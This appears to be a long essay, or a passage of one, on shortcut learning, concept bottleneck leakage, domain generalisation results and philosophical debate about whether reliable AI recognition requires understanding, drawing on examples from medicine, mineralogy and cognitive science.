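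Matching pictures to described traits can make AI systems more accurate at classifying them. In *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026), Chen, Ho and colleagues had vision-language models describe the traits in a few labelled pictures, then classify new pictures by matching them to those traits. On specialised material, such as medical scans and industrial inspection images, this had the highest overall accuracy of the methods tested, including further training on the same examples. It helped only where the categories differed in traits that the model could describe.

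But a trait's score can contain information about things other than the trait, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two traits, "is a 3" and "is a 4". If the scores were only true or false, the model could be certain about 3s and 4s but would have to guess for the other eight digits, of which four are odd and four even. Its accuracy could not exceed 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. In practice, the model can do much better because the scores are probabilities. The first network might score "is a 3" at 2% for a 5 but only 1% for an 8, and the second network can learn to use such differences to tell odd from even.

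*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above what the true traits allow, so a score of 90% on the digits would mean 30 points of leakage. Correcting a trait in such a model can make its answer worse, because replacing 2% with zero removes the leaked information. Engineers can limit leakage by rounding every trait to yes or no, an approach that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses.

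Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of traits are usually incomplete. If a list omits scales, for example, a model that uses only the listed traits may be unable to identify reptiles. The paper's solution is to train the model to answer correctly even after someone has set every trait to its true value. The model can then use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

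The paper leaves shortcuts aside, on the grounds that they affect all neural networks. But leakage can hide a shortcut. If the score for webbed feet also carries information about a beach, every listed trait may look right even though the answer depends on the beach.

A model's accuracy does not show whether it uses the traits according to what their names mean. In *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Jiang, Mehta and colleagues cite findings that a large enough list of random words can work about as well as meaningful traits. In many recent models, each trait score is a weighted sum of the numbers representing the picture. With enough different words, the second network can reconstruct all those numbers and ignore what the words mean. Eight yes-or-no traits could in principle separate 200 bird species, since they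 allow 256 combinations, but one system used 10,000.

### Features that hold across environments

Engineers may not know which features are stable but still know that their data come from different hospitals, museums or groups of people. Group-robust training uses this knowledge to choose a recogniser by its worst group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the objective as

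minimise over h: max over G of R_G(h)

where h is a possible recogniser, G is one of the known groups, and R_G(h) is the average loss of h on that group. "Max over G" selects the group with the highest loss, and training looks for the recogniser that makes this loss as low as possible. Ordinary training minimises the sum of π_G × R_G(h) over all groups, where π_G is the group's share of the data, so a small group has little influence.

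Suppose most specimens come from the first museum, which puts gold on dark velvet, and a few come from a second museum that does the reverse. Group-robust training would favour the density rule, which works equally well in both museums, over the rule that relies mostly on the backdrop and fails in the second museum.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features whose best weights are the same in every environment. In the first museum, the best weights are 2 for density and 8 for the backdrop. In the second, they are 2 and −8. Only the density weight is the same in both, so the method should discard the backdrop.

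These methods often fail to beat ordinary training in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a standard comparison of nine training methods on seven image datasets. Each test held back one environment from training, such as drawings or a particular wildlife camera site. The researchers gave every method the same number of attempts to find good settings and trained 45,900 networks in all.

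| Method | Average, seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group-robust training | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

The best of the nine methods averaged 67.2%, only 0.2 points above ordinary training. The two specialised methods in the table fall behind mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet. On the other six datasets, the three methods average between 70.9% and 71.3%.

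The coloured digits deliberately test for shortcuts, because the link between colour and label changes between environments. Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage there, but only when the researchers chose its settings using data from the test environment, which engineers would not normally have. Most of the other datasets test something different, such as recognising cartoons after training on photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether any method should be expected to do that. DomainBed is therefore better evidence about changes of style than about shortcuts that reverse.

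Newer results are similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative objective that did significantly better overall than ordinary training. ERM++, a more carefully tuned form of ordinary training, came closest, but its 0.8-point lead could be due to chance. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a result in which ERM++ beat the recent specialised methods on DomainBed. But the paper also proves that pooling all the data is not the best approach when the right answer for the same input depends on the environment. For example, if a museum labels a stone pyrite and a mine labels the same stone ore, a model needs to know which of them it is labelling the stone for.

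Another weakness of group-robust training is that someone has to specify the groups. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that omitting a group can leave it worse off than ordinary training would. Their method needs no group labels. It finds the kinds of example for which an ordinary model gives the correct answer a low probability, then makes a limited correction for them. On intensive-care records, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2%. Generative classifiers also improved the worst group's accuracy without group labels.

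### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

Suppose the first museum also lights its gold more warmly than its pyrite, and the warmth of the light has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1, like the density reading. The best rule on the museum's specimens is then density + 4 × backdrop + warmth. If engineers prevent the recogniser from using the backdrop, the best rule becomes density + warmth.

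| Rule | Conditions as in training | Backdrop reversed | Lighting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, backdrop and warmth | 99.3% | 20.7% | 94.9% |
| Density and warmth | 92.1% | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| Density only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Removing the backdrop solves the intended problem. But without it, the recogniser does no better than chance when the lighting is reversed, because the backdrop had also been compensating for misleading light.

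In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a watermark to every test picture, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The rise was 52 points for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted to discourage the use of texture. The researchers concluded that suppressing texture had made this model rely more on the watermark.

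That comparison is weak by itself because the test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference amounts to six pictures. The network trained on repainted pictures also lost less accuracy across all categories, 17.3 points compared with 26.7. Better evidence comes from UrbanCars, a dataset in which the researchers controlled two shortcuts, the background and a nearby object. They report that several methods designed to reduce reliance on shortcuts made a network rely less on one and more on the other.

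Larger models and collections reduced the effect of the watermark but did not eliminate it. Versions of CLIP lost only 3.6 to 4.9 points overall, but their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, perhaps because many web images of cartons also have watermarks. The researchers' own method alters each known shortcut separately during training, so someone must still list the shortcuts.

### Built-in knowledge or more data

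Many AI researchers expect general methods with more data to overtake systems with built-in knowledge. AlphaFold is a good example. The part of AlphaFold 2 that builds the structure was designed so that rotating or shifting a protein would make no difference. According to Wohlwend and colleagues, AlphaFold 3 dropped this design and instead learned from randomly rotated and shifted examples. It also handles many more kinds of molecule. Its success shows that the built-in symmetry was not essential, but so much else changed that it is unclear whether dropping the symmetry helped.

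The engineers still used their knowledge that rotation does not matter, but they put it into the training examples. Boltz-1 offers some evidence about when building in such knowledge helps. Its developers added a step that lines up successive versions of a structure, so that differences in rotation do not cause errors. The step made more difference when they trained on only part of the data, and it made little difference to the final model.

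More data can also improve predictions without any new physics. In *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery*, Elton and Estep (2026) trained an existing model further on measurements of how strongly molecules bind to viral proteins. The correlation between its predictions and the measurements rose from 0.5 to 0.7. But preparing the data took knowledge of biology. Many viruses produce one long protein that is later cut into several working ones, and 31% of the viral records in a major database needed the long sequence split before training.

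Built-in knowledge can be wrong, and then more data may not correct it. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to identify traits that could never apply to a category, and blocked those traits from counting in the category's favour. If the language model wrongly rules out a trait, no picture can make that trait count. Even Newton's law of gravity is slightly wrong. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts, which Einstein's theory explains. Over 30 years that is only about 13 arcseconds, so building in Newton's laws was reasonable for the solar system data, but it would be a poor choice for studying such deviations. Boltz steering reduces the risk from wrong built-in knowledge by allowing a range of bond lengths rather than requiring one exact value.

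The evidence favours building in a rule when it is well established for every condition of interest and the data are scarce or lack the variation a model needs to learn it. The evidence also favours building in a rule when breaking it makes an answer useless, as with overlapping atoms. General training has the advantage when engineers can collect or simulate the relevant variation, or when people can list only some of the features that matter, as with bird traits. Even then, engineers need to know enough about the object to collect examples that vary the features a model could use as shortcuts.

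## Is understanding needed if recognition is reliable?

Engineers can use their knowledge of an object to build a better recogniser, but neither the finished system nor its users need to have that knowledge. Whether the system understands, whether its users understand and whether anyone can rely on it are therefore separate questions. A nurse can rely on a thermometer, which understands nothing, without knowing why the liquid in it expands. In the orbit experiments, by contrast, language models mostly failed to predict the forces, although they could surely state the law of gravitation. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) adds that understanding a phenomenon is different from understanding how an AI system produced its answer.

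### Leaving it to the experts

Few people who own gold know its atomic number, and many could not tell gold from a good imitation. They can still use the word "gold" correctly because other members of their community have a method for recognising it. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, calls this a division of linguistic labour. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms. Someone who identifies a bird with a phone app relies on others in much the same way.

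Experts can recognise a substance without knowing its defining property. Assayers tested gold with touchstones and acids for centuries before anyone knew that the number of protons in its atoms defines it. Their tests were reliable, but the assayers could not predict which substances would defeat them. Platinum, which reached Europe in the eighteenth century, is denser than gold and just as resistant to nitric acid, and swindlers used it to adulterate gold.

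The division of labour also requires somebody to have a better test than appearance. If a classifier replaces the assayers and its owners have no other way to test gold, nobody can catch its mistakes. Putnam's argument shows that users can do without knowing how to test gold, but not that the whole community can.

### Recognising at a glance

Experts often recognise something before they can say why. According to *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, expert radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after seeing them for half a second. Untrained people did no better than chance even with unlimited time. In *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018), 23 radiologists viewed earlier mammograms of women who later developed breast cancer. These mammograms had originally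 been reported as normal, and some contained no visible sign of cancer, yet the radiologists could still detect that something was wrong.

A glance may give more than a vague impression, though. In *Finding cancer in mammograms*, radiologists who saw an image for a quarter of a second could also locate the abnormality better than chance.

These experiments show that experts can recognise disease without first working through an explanation. They don't show that understanding is unnecessary, because the radiologists had years of medical training, and nobody has separated the effect of studying anatomy from the effect of seeing thousands of images. Better-than-chance accuracy is also far from reliable enough for diagnosis.

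Quick recognition can mislead doctors much as a shortcut misleads a network. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* describes doctors who misdiagnosed a patient because the case looked like a disease they had recently seen. Irrelevant details of earlier cases may also mislead them, but *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* notes that only a few studies, with modest samples, have tested this kind of reasoning in medicine. Doctors can at least fall back on other methods, such as a biopsy.

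### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has never required explanations as strictly as critics of AI suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed this theory was false. London concludes that where causal knowledge is patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can lead to avoidable deaths.

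This argument is powerful, but it does not justify trusting a benchmark score. A randomised trial gives a drug to some patients and not to others, so it can show that the drug helps even if nobody knows how. A benchmark only shows how often a classifier's answers match the labels. An equivalent trial would let some doctors use the classifier and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose doctors did not use it. London also calls for trials that measure patients' outcomes, and would restrict each system to tasks where it has passed such tests.

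One of London's own examples shows why knowledge of the subject still matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave lower risk scores to patients with asthma than to other patients. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London says the network was right about who would die under standard care, but using its scores to decide who needs care would be a mistake.

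That is correct, but someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to avoid the mistake. If a hospital used the scores to send asthma patients home, it would take away the care that had made the scores accurate. More testing on past records would not have revealed the danger.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews this debate and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. The asthma example supports this distinction, because a doctor who checks the score may have the knowledge the network lacks.

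### When appearance and kind come apart

In the late seventeenth century, John Locke distinguished the nominal essence of a thing from its real essence. The nominal essence of gold is the set of qualities people associate with the name, such as being yellow, heavy and easy to hammer into shape. The real essence is the hidden structure that produces those qualities. Locke thought people sort things by nominal essence because they don't know the real one. An image classifier also sorts things by observable qualities, though not necessarily the ones people would choose.

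In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "gold" and "water" refer to things with a certain underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what it is. Kripke argued that gold would still be gold if we discovered that it had only looked yellow because of an optical illusion, and that an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but had the internal structure of a reptile would not be a tiger. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and argued that the liquid would not be water.

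If they are right, a thing can have every visible feature of a kind without belonging to it. That explains how recognition by appearance can fail, but how often it fails depends on whether people encounter look-alikes. Many people have mistaken pyrite for gold, but nobody has encountered Putnam's imaginary liquid. Recognising a thing by its appearance can be perfectly reliable where there are no look-alikes, as it was for the mushroom pickers before they moved to where death caps grow.

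The account also fits some categories better than others. A chemical element has a single defining property, but biologists disagree about what defines a species, and pneumonia has many causes. Categories like species and pneumonia may have no single hidden property for a system to miss.

### Reliable under which conditions?

Any claim that a system is reliable applies only to certain conditions. Suppose a system correctly identifies all 3,000 cases in a random sample from one hospital. With 95% confidence, its error rate at that hospital is below about 1 in 1,000. But the system could fail every time on a condition that makes up 1 in 1,000 cases there, because a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of including no such case (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If this condition makes up a fifth of the cases at another hospital, the system's accuracy there could be as low as 80%.

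Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, make a similar point against "indifferentists", who think it doesn't matter how a model reaches its answers as long as they are right. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. The model's record on similar patients would help the doctor decide whether to trust it. But which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor also needs to know whether the model's answer came from a sound internal process.

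Their argument is more convincing for unusual patients than for routine use. A hospital can check a random sample of each week's cases without deciding which ones resemble earlier cases. If it checks 100 and accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, errors will rise from about 5 to about 20, which staff should notice even if they don't know the cause. But this works only if the correct answers become known quickly. A missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and someone may learn that a mushroom was a death cap only after it has poisoned them.

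It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it understands. Queloz and Beckmann call language models "polyphonic" because many internal mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. A model may have a sound mechanism that has too little influence on the answer. People who can explain something well can usually also use it to make predictions, but we can less safely assume this of a language model. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that deep learning systems often have some understanding, but that it is "fractured" and falls short of the scientific ideal, partly because it only weakly unifies what the system has learned.

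### What understanding adds

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every experiment. They say scientists would still want to understand how it made its predictions. They use a definition by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, in which scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands Newton's law can see at once that doubling a planet's distance from the sun reduces the sun's pull to a quarter. Someone who has only a list of correct forces may not know what to expect at a distance that isn't on the list.

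Understanding a result lets people use it to solve other problems. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes AI programs that designed quantum physics experiments no human had found. The designs worked, but physicists usually needed weeks to understand one. Krenn's team then built a program called Theseus, which represents each experiment as a simplified graph. From one of its solutions, the researchers recognised a principle for producing entangled particles and extended it to more complex cases.

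Krenn and colleagues also propose two conditions, either of which would show that a machine has scientific understanding. The machine could recognise a theory's consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or it could pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test of the second condition, a student learns a theory from a human or a machine, and a referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

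Krenn and Champion concede that "without exact calculation" is hard to apply to a computer program and that the teaching test is impractical on a large scale. The test is also weak in principle, because a language model trained on many physics textbooks might teach gravitation very well yet fail to apply the law, as the models in the orbit experiments did. The student would have learned real physics, but the teaching would be poor evidence of what the model relies on when it makes predictions.

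Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks when people can come to understand a phenomenon by using a model whose workings they cannot follow. Her answer depends on "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| Network's task | Evidence linking the model to the phenomenon | What people can learn from it, according to Sullivan |
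|---|---|---|
| Identify melanoma from photographs of skin | Extensive medical knowledge connects a mole's appearance to cancer | Why certain moles need a biopsy |
| Predict disease from patient records | Partial, since some predictions seem to depend on which tests doctors ordered | That such prediction is possible, and which correlations deserve study |
| Predict sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak, since the network also uses grooming and photographic conventions | Nothing about the origins of sexual orientation |

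The third network had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women when given five photographs of each person. Its creators took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both facial features and sexual orientation. Sullivan objects that the network's success does not show that it relies on features shaped by hormones.

Sullivan is right that accuracy cannot provide the missing evidence, but opacity may matter more than she allows. The link between a mole's appearance and melanoma is well established, yet one skin-lesion classifier relied on doctors' ink marks. Medical knowledge about moles cannot justify an answer based on ink. People therefore need to know which features a network uses to tell whether the evidence supports its answers. Sullivan accepts that they need a general idea of this and suggests heat maps as one way to get it, but these have proved unreliable.

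### People take shortcuts too

People also settle for simple rules that sometimes fail. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 207 people sorted pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, which gave eight kinds. A rule based on one feature, such as the wings, was right for six kinds and wrong for the other two. After each of 240 attempts, participants learned whether they had been right.

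Some people saw the exceptions mixed in throughout training, while others saw them become more or less common as it went on. The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's exact sequence of bugs. The table shows what people and networks had learned by the final test.

| Exceptions during training | People using only the simple rule | People who also learned the exceptions | Networks using only the simple rule | Networks that also learned the exceptions |
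|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed in throughout | 30.2% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 41.3% |
| Increasingly common | 22.2% | 65.3% | 19.4% | 51.4% |
| Decreasingly common | 56.9% | 19.4% | 58.3% | 29.2% |

Early in training, people who saw the exceptions mixed in throughout got 44% of them right, which is below chance and suggests that many were applying the simple rule. Someone who uses only that rule is right 75% of the time when all eight kinds are equally common, but 50% of the time when exceptions make up half the cases. People and networks resemble each other partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' settings to match human accuracy.

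People don't always favour the same features as networks. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and convolutional networks to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Both the overall shape and a second feature, such as the colour of one segment, indicated the category. In one version, the second feature was present in every training picture and the shape in only 80%. People relied on shape and overlooked local features that predicted the category better, whereas the networks relied more on local features as those features became more predictive. People failed to learn from such features even when the researchers removed the shape or told them what kind of local feature to look for.

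A preference for shape protects people from many shortcuts, because an object's shape usually stays the same when its surroundings change. But this preference is an inductive bias and does not require any understanding of the object. In this experiment, it made people miss the more reliable feature.

### Meaning and appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, compared what people and networks treat as similar. They used 4.7 million human judgements covering 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three objects, such as a guitar, an elephant and a chair, and chose the odd one out. The researchers simulated 20 million such choices for the network VGG-16, using 24,102 pictures of the same objects. For each set of three pictures, they compared the network's internal numbers for each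 pair, found the most similar pair and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out.

They then searched for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged whether each one concerned meaning (such as being related to food) or appearance (such as being round or green). Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, while more of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did, though the difference was smaller for CLIP. Overall, the similarities between objects for people and for VGG-16 had a correlation of 0.55.

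In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world*, Mahner says such differences affect how much people can trust AI systems, even ones that behave like people. But a system that uses different features can be just as reliable, or more reliable if its features are more stable. The experiment also measured judgements of similarity rather than recognition. People picking the odd one out may think about what the objects are for, and Mahner and colleagues leave open whether people mainly use appearance when they only have to recognise an object.

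One dimension in VGG-16 gives a specific reason for concern. It seemed to represent animals, and the usual methods for interpreting networks supported that label. But compared directly with the human version, it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh. Cages often appear in photographs of animals, so the network may have partly learned to represent the surroundings instead of the animal.
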